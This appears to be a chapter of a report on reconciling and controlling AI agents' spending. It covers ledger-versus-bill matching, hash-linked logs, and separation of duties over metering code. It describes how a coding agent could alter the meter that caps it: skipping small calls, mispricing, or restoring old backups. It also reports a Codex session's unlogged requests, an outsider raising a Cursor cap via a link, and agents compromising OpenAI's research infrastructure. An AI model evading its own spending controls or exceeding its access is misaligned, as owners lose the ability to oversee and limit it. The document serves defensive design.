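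3. Use the same period and time zone for both records. The developer in the Codex case first placed some of the requests on the morning of July 20, but in the supplier's records they belonged to July 19.
4. Match the records line by line, by key, day and request number.
5. Find the cause of each difference and correct the ledger with a new entry.
6. Keep the period open until late charges have arrived.

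Suppose the laboratory's ledger shows $1,960 of model use for a month, but the supplier bills $2,140. The reconciler traces the $180 difference to four causes.

| Cause | Effect on the ledger total | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The ledger dated the last evening's calls to the next month | $40 too low | Move them to the right month |
| The supplier raised a price | $15 too low | Update the price the meter uses |
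| A crash left money reserved | $30 too high | Release it after checking with the supplier |
| Someone used a key missing from the ledger | $155 too low | Cancel the key and find out who used it |

The differences partly cancel out, so the reconciler has to match individual lines. If crashes had left $210 reserved instead of $30, the ledger would also have shown $2,140. A reconciler who compared only the totals would have missed the $155.

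Matching is much easier if each agent has its own key. The developer could not calculate how much of Google's bill came from the Codex session, because the same key also served the app's customers. A common billing format, such as FOCUS, also helps. FOCUS has covered tokens since version 1.2, but Microsoft notes that a breakdown by token type is still planned for a future release. For now, anyone reconciling input and output tokens separately may have to rely on each supplier's own format.

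The same method can find agents that the owner doesn't know about. Oswal and Cadeddu propose comparing the agents that appear in a company's code, those that are running, and those that hold credentials. A running program that holds a credential but appears in no code is more worrying than an agent that exists only in code, which is harmless until someone runs it. They have built this search as a separate tool but have not yet added it to the system that approves agents' actions.

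Suppliers make mistakes as well. Sohail (2026), in *Anthropic’s Terrifying Billing Glitch Charged A Software Developer $16.6 Million*, reports that the developer's dashboard showed $0.00 at the time of the $16.6 million charge. The owner's ledger is useful evidence in such a dispute if it is detailed enough. When the Codex developer complained, OpenAI's support staff asked for the IDs of a few requests. The developer had none because request logging had been off and OpenAI could not add the missing records later.

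An owner whose credits are free has no bill to compare with its own records. In March 2026, human attackers stole a key from METR that gave access to publicly available models, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR (2026) reports that the model's developer had provided the credits for free, so staff had no rising bill to alert them. The supplier offered no way to put a spending limit on the key, and the staff were used to heavy traffic from their own experiments. An owner in this position has to reconcile usage instead, by asking the supplier for the number of tokens or requests under each key.

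Reconciliation also lags, so the overshoot formula applies to it. A monthly comparison can leave a stray key in use for a month. The owner could add a short daily check that compares only the number of requests under each key on the bill and in the agent's log. For the Codex session on July 19, this check would have shown 1,917 requests on the bill and none in the log.

### What a tamper-evident log misses

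Owners sometimes hope that a tamper-evident log will make reconciliation unnecessary. The usual design links entries with hashes. If *e*ᵢ is entry number *i* and *H* is the hash function, the code for that entry is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Each code therefore depends on all the entries before it. Suppose the laboratory's log records a $140 pump, $60 of gloves and $25 of filters. If someone later changes the pump's price to $40, the first code no longer matches its entry. Recalculating the first code changes the second, which changes the third. Anyone who kept the original third code can detect the alteration without having kept the entries.

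Removing the newest entry is harder to detect. If someone deletes the entry for the filters, the entries for the pump and gloves still form a valid chain. To detect the deletion, the owner needs a copy of the latest code somewhere the person or program deleting the entry cannot reach. If the log sends that code to the reconciler every hour, nobody can remove older entries unnoticed, but someone could still remove an entry less than an hour old.

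Write-once storage instead prevents stored entries from being changed or deleted until a set period ends. This protects the filters as soon as their entry is stored, but it also means that a wrong entry can't be changed or deleted during that period.

The table compares both with a supplier's bill that reaches the reconciler directly. It assumes the owner keeps a recent copy of the latest hash.

| Problem | Hash-linked log | Write-once storage | Supplier's bill |
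|---|---|---|---|
| Someone changes an old amount | detects it | prevents it | reveals it |
| Someone deletes an old entry | detects it | prevents it | reveals it |
| The meter records too little | misses it | misses it | reveals it |
| An agent uses a key outside the ledger | misses it | misses it | reveals it |
| An agent gives a false purpose | misses it | misses it | misses it |

The bill catches more kinds of error than the log, but it arrives later and usually can't show who changed an entry or when. The owner benefits from having both because the log can help show this. Neither is enough to detect a false purpose given for a purchase, so someone has to compare the purchase with the approved plan.

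Neither kind of log can detect an event that never reached it. All 1,917 of the Codex session's API requests could have been missing from a hash-linked log of the agent's own activity without breaking a link. Numbering the entries wouldn't have helped either, since the missing requests would never have received numbers. The same is true of records lost before they are written, as happened in Jing's tests with several simultaneous writers.

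If a meter writes an entry every minute, even when the agent has used nothing, the reconciler can tell an hour without usage from an hour when the meter had stopped. These entries still don't reveal spending through another key, because the meter records only the usage that passes through it.

Oswal and Cadeddu recommend that every exported set of records state the period it covers and whether it is complete. If the system can't determine that the records are complete, it should mark them as incomplete. They got this wrong in their own system at first and had to fix it. An accurate label on the Codex log would have described it as a record of requests made by Codex itself and stated that spending by any programs Codex had started was unknown.

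## Who may change the accounting system itself

A reconciler can check every line of the ledger against the supplier's bill, but someone else maintains the software that produces the ledger. In most companies an administrator can assign roles, raise caps, replace the meter's code and delete logs. The administrator, or anyone who can act through her, can therefore undo any separation between an agent and its account. An owner who has decided what the agent may do also has to decide which people and programs may change the accounting system.

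### Changing the ledger through the meter's code

Suppose the laboratory has a coding agent that maintains its internal software, including the meter. The agent may spend $500 a week on model calls and has no permission to add, edit or delete ledger entries. It can still change what the ledger shows through ordinary maintenance:

- Someone asks the agent to speed up the meter, so it makes the meter skip calls that cost less than one cent. If the agent makes 20,000 calls a week at $0.004 each, the ledger omits $80.
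- The meter multiplies tokens by a price in a settings file. The agent updates the file and types $0.40 per million tokens instead of $4. Fifty million tokens then cost $200 but appear as $20.
- On Thursday the agent repairs a damaged database by restoring Tuesday night's backup. Wednesday's entries, worth $140, disappear, and the agent can spend that $140 again.

All three could be honest mistakes. Comparing the ledger with the supplier's bill would reveal them, but until someone does, the harness enforces the cap using the wrong balance.

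An agent effectively has the permissions of any program whose code it can change. Restricting agents to proposing changes is a safeguard only if someone the agent cannot control has to approve them. If a second agent approves the proposal and a third deploys it, all under settings that the first can edit, the first agent can in effect change the accounting system.

### How much of the code agents write

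This route matters because agents now write most of the new code at some leading AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code being merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's finance chief put the share at "90%-plus" (Thubron, *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code*). Google's chief executive wrote that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code in April, up from 50 percent the previous fall, and that engineers approved it (Pichai, 2026, *Cloud Next ‘26*).

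Thubron warns that some companies count new code, while others count shipped code or AI-assisted work. None of these figures is specific to metering or billing software. But where agents write three-quarters of all new code, they will probably also write the metering code unless someone deliberately prevents it.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product of about a million lines of code built by a team at OpenAI. Codex agents wrote all of it, including the tests, the release tools, the scripts that manage the code repository, the definitions of the dashboards that staff watch, and the programs that check whether the code follows the team's rules. People may review changes but don't have to, and agents often merge their own.

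Lopopolo defends having few checks that can block a change, arguing that mistakes are quick to fix and waiting delays work. The product was an internal beta, and Lopopolo cautions that the approach depends on tools built for that repository. The reasoning is weaker for a meter, because a programmer can correct the price file in a minute but that won't recover money the agent has spent in the meantime.

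### Controls on changes to the meter

The table shows how seven common controls would have affected the coding agent's three mistakes.

| Control | Skipping small calls | Wrong price | Old backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate repository and deployment rights | prevents it | prevents it if the price file is there too | no effect |
| Review from outside the agent's reach | may catch it | may catch it | no effect |
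| Signed build | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Digest of the approved version, kept elsewhere | reveals it if nobody approved the change | same, if the digest covers the price file | no effect |
| Two approvers for settings and restores | no effect | may catch it | may catch it |
| Time-limited administrator access | no effect | no effect | limits when it can happen |
| Copy of the log at another organization | no effect | no effect | reveals the missing entries |

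Keeping the meter's code in a separate repository lets the laboratory give the coding agent access to everything else. The laboratory also needs someone other than the meter's programmer to deploy new versions, similar to Clark and Wilson's rule that whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. *Control 2.8*, part of an unofficial framework for financial firms that build agents with Microsoft's tools, assigns creating, reviewing, approving, deploying and configuring to five different roles.

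The same framework warns that rules applied to groups of users may not cover automated programs, a gap that is important for agents. Companies often assign roles through these groups, but a program may log in with its own credentials and belong to none of them. *Control 2.8* recommends listing these identities separately and reviewing their permissions every quarter.

Even if the meter has a separate repository, agents may be able to change its behavior through code it uses from elsewhere. Lopopolo's team prefers shared packages to one-off code, which is sensible for most software. But if the meter uses a shared package to round numbers, any agent that maintains the package can change how the meter rounds. The laboratory has to keep its own copy of that code or review each update before the meter uses it.

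Code review catches some bad changes but misses many. Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they merge, and estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service. Anthropic also expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. A reviewer of the meter can do better by testing it with known usage. She could make ten calls that cost exactly $1.37 in total, some of them under a cent, and check that the ledger shows $1.37. The coding agent should not write this test or be able to change it.

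A build turns source code into the program that runs, and a signature lets others check where that program came from. The *Build* track of SLSA, a published specification for protecting software from tampering, defines three levels of protection. At the first, a company records how it built the program. At the second, a hosted build service signs the record, which protects against tampering after the build. The third adds a hardened build service to protect against tampering during the build. The version of the meter that skips small calls would still get a valid signature at the second or third level, because its fault is in the source code, which SLSA covers in a separate track.

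In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing stored digests (file hashes) of the gate's code and policy file where the agent could not write, so that any later change could be detected. Someone still has to compare the digests with what is running, and a match does not mean that the code is correct. If Jing had stored a digest of the version that lost ledger entries, it would have matched while the entries disappeared.

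All of these rules are harder to follow in an emergency. If the meter fails at night, an engineer may need full access at once. With time-limited access, she receives the administrator role for perhaps two hours, and the system records what she does. If this happens twelve times a year, the role is active for 24 hours instead of 8,760, and a stolen login doesn't give administrator access the rest of the time. The role's expiry doesn't undo her changes, so before closing the incident, someone else should compare the digests and cancel any credentials or scheduled jobs created during those two hours.

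The engineer may also hand the emergency to an agent. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster, and it found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Few companies would want to give up that speed, but if the failed system is the meter, the laboratory could let the agent diagnose the fault on a copy and have a person apply the repair.

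A copy of the log at another organization protects against a restored backup, because the laboratory's administrator can't roll back both. It wouldn't have protected against the wrong price, which would have been copied too. The laboratory also has to check who can administer its account there. If its own administrator can delete the copy or close the account, the second organization adds little protection.

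### The Cursor spending limit

A company can lose control of a spending cap without any code change if the product lets the wrong people edit the cap. Cursor is an AI coding tool that charges teams for use beyond their plan. *Two Clicks to $1M*, by the software security firm OX Security, describes how a new developer there used up the team's monthly Cursor budget within hours. When he was notified that he had passed the limit, he opened his settings and found he could raise the whole team's limit to more than $1 million, although he was not an administrator. The administrator received no notification.

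He had custody because he could use the service, and authorization because he could set the cap. Cursor's documentation stated that "admins can increase the limit", which was true but could easily lead a customer to think that only admins could. OX Security also showed that an outsider could raise the limit by getting a team member to open a link. The outsider didn't need an administrator's login because the member's own permissions were enough. An agent working under a member's login might have the same power.

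OX Security told Cursor about the problem on December 3, 2025 and had received no reply when it published. ITPro's *Developer accidentally spends company’s entire Cursor budget in one sitting* includes a response from AWS but none from Cursor. OX Security had criticized AWS because Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, has no spending cap by default. AWS replied that this is not a security issue, since customers can set quotas and budgets and decide who may change them. That is correct, but it helps only customers who know they have to set these controls.

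Who can change a team's spend limit in Cursor now depends on the plan. According to Cursor's *Spend limits*, only administrators can change it on the newer plan, the X Subscription. On the older Teams and Enterprise plans, any member can still change it unless an administrator has turned on the "Only Admins Can Edit Usage Settings" setting. Enterprise administrators can see changes to that setting in an audit log.

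Even if the setting is restricted, Cursor applies the highest limit when an Enterprise user has limits from several sources. A user with a personal limit of $200 in a group with a limit of $1,000 could spend $1,000. In *Cursor Team Spend Limit keeps auto-increasing despite fixed setting*, one customer reports that a fixed team limit rose by itself about every hour. Cursor does offer a limit that follows the size of the team, and one forum post isn't enough to tell whether this was a fault or a misunderstanding. An owner can check for both problems by comparing the limit in force with the one she approved.

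Other suppliers have been stricter. OX Security tested products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Windsurf and found that ordinary users could not change the limits. In ChatGPT Enterprise, even administrators can't configure usage limits; only workspace owners can, according to OpenAI's *Setting usage limits for custom roles in ChatGPT Enterprise*, although the default is still no limit.

### Two approvers for a change of policy

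If only administrators can change a cap, each of them can still raise it alone. Fireblocks, which makes software that companies use to hold and transfer digital currency, advises customers to require two approvers for any change to their policy rules, so that an agent's spending authority "cannot be widened silently". These rules can set a maximum per payment, a maximum per day and a list of permitted recipients. As in AgentCore Payments, the agent holds no keys, and the service checks each payment before signing it.

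Suppose one of the laboratory's two managers proposes raising the daily limit from $100 to $1,000. The limit stays at $100 until the other approves. This protects the laboratory if one manager is careless or an attacker steals her login. It fails if the managers collude, or if the second approves whatever the first proposes.

The laboratory should also require both managers to approve any change to the required number of approvers, the list of approvers, or the way approvers log in. Otherwise, one manager could reduce the required number from two to one and then raise the limit alone. She could also create a second approver's account and use both. Similarly, an agent with access to both managers' logins would count as two approvers.

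Fireblocks' product documentation page shows that a company can buy this arrangement today. It contains no tests of the rule, so it doesn't show how often the rule stops a bad change.

### Does another guardian help?

A skeptic could object that each of these controls moves the problem to another role without solving it. The reviewer checks the meter, but an administrator chooses the reviewer, and someone else appoints the administrator. A guardian added to watch the administrator would also need oversight.

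The objection is correct about adding guardians. If at most one other party controls each party's permissions, following the chain of control upward eventually leads to a party nobody controls or back to one already on the chain, because the number of parties is finite. Making the chain longer does not change this. L3M's chain of permissions ends in a grant that a person writes. Software standards have the same feature. An early draft of SLSA barred everyone from altering a project's history, even with several approvals, but let trusted platform administrators do so if two of them agreed.

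A circular chain of approval can still be useful. If two managers must approve each other's changes, neither can loosen the rules alone. The owner still has to trust them not to collude, as accountants do whenever they separate duties, but this is better than trusting one person completely.

The owner can also reduce the amount of code that has to be trusted. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI merged about 1,500 changes in five months, or around ten a day. Reviewing them carefully, at half an hour each, would take five hours a day. If the laboratory separates out a small core that prices each call, compares the price with the balance and posts the entry, that core might change six times in the same period, and a reviewer could spend a whole day on each change. Jing's entire system is about one six-hundredth the size of the OpenAI team's product. Reports, forecasts and dashboards can stay outside the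 core, where agents may change them freely, as long as these tools can only read the ledger and the reconciler doesn't rely on them.

Outside custody limits the damage if the core fails anyway. Fireblocks recommends keeping only a working budget in the account that an agent spends from, because the agent can't lose more than the balance, whatever the policy rules allow. Suppose the laboratory keeps its reserves at a bank and adds $500 a week to the agent's account, and no agent or policy administrator can change that transfer. If the next inspection would reveal any tampering, the overshoot formula for late charges applies, with the weekly transfer as the rate and the time between inspections as the lag. Quarterly inspections then limit the loss to 13 × $500 = $6,500 and monthly ones to about $2,000, plus whatever was in the account at the start. This limit holds even if the meter is wrong,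 but the owner still has to trust the bank and trust the inspector to check properly.

The inspector should come from outside the group that runs the system and choose for herself which changes to examine. For a sample of deployments, she can compare the running code with the approved digests and ask the people who approved it what they checked. She should also try to raise a cap with an ordinary member's login, which would take a minute on Cursor's older plans.

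### When one company owns the agent, the meter and the auditor

These measures assume that some of the records come from outside the organization. An AI company may train the model, run agents on its own machines, have those agents write the software that meters their usage, and employ the auditor. No supplier bills it for tokens, so when a reconciler compares the meter's total with the cluster's usage report, both figures may come from software that the same agents maintain.

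A company can partly make up for the missing bill by comparing the ledger with its physical capacity. A company with 100 machines has 100 × 168 = 16,800 machine-hours a week. If the ledger shows 15,900 hours of use and technicians recorded 500 hours of idle time and repairs, 400 hours are unexplained. The count of machines should come from purchase records or a walk through the data center, since agents may maintain the inventory too. Electricity bills are another outside record, though a coarse one. Neither check would reveal work that an agent charged to the wrong project.

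A company that owns everything can act quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labor in its research organization. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that runs training environments, then restored it with significant new restrictions. It could do this without a supplier's permission. But the public account came from OpenAI, about seven weeks later, and outsiders had little means of checking it.

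An internal auditor can be a useful check on a company's agents because the company also wants to keep them from misusing computing time. The auditor is a less reliable check when the company would prefer a particular answer, for example that its agents stayed within the limits it had promised regulators. Reporting to the board instead of the manager who runs the agents gives the auditor some protection, but the company still pays the auditor's salary and controls the logs.

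An outside inspector can disagree in public, as METR (2026) did when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with automated research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and criticized, among other things, the sample size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had cited. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence that was not public, and that METR had seen only some of it. An inspector of a company's resource accounts would face a similar difficulty, and would need to choose which records to see and take them directly from the machines, the bank and the electricity supplier. If the company picks the records, the inspector can test whether they agree with one another but cannot tell what they leave out.
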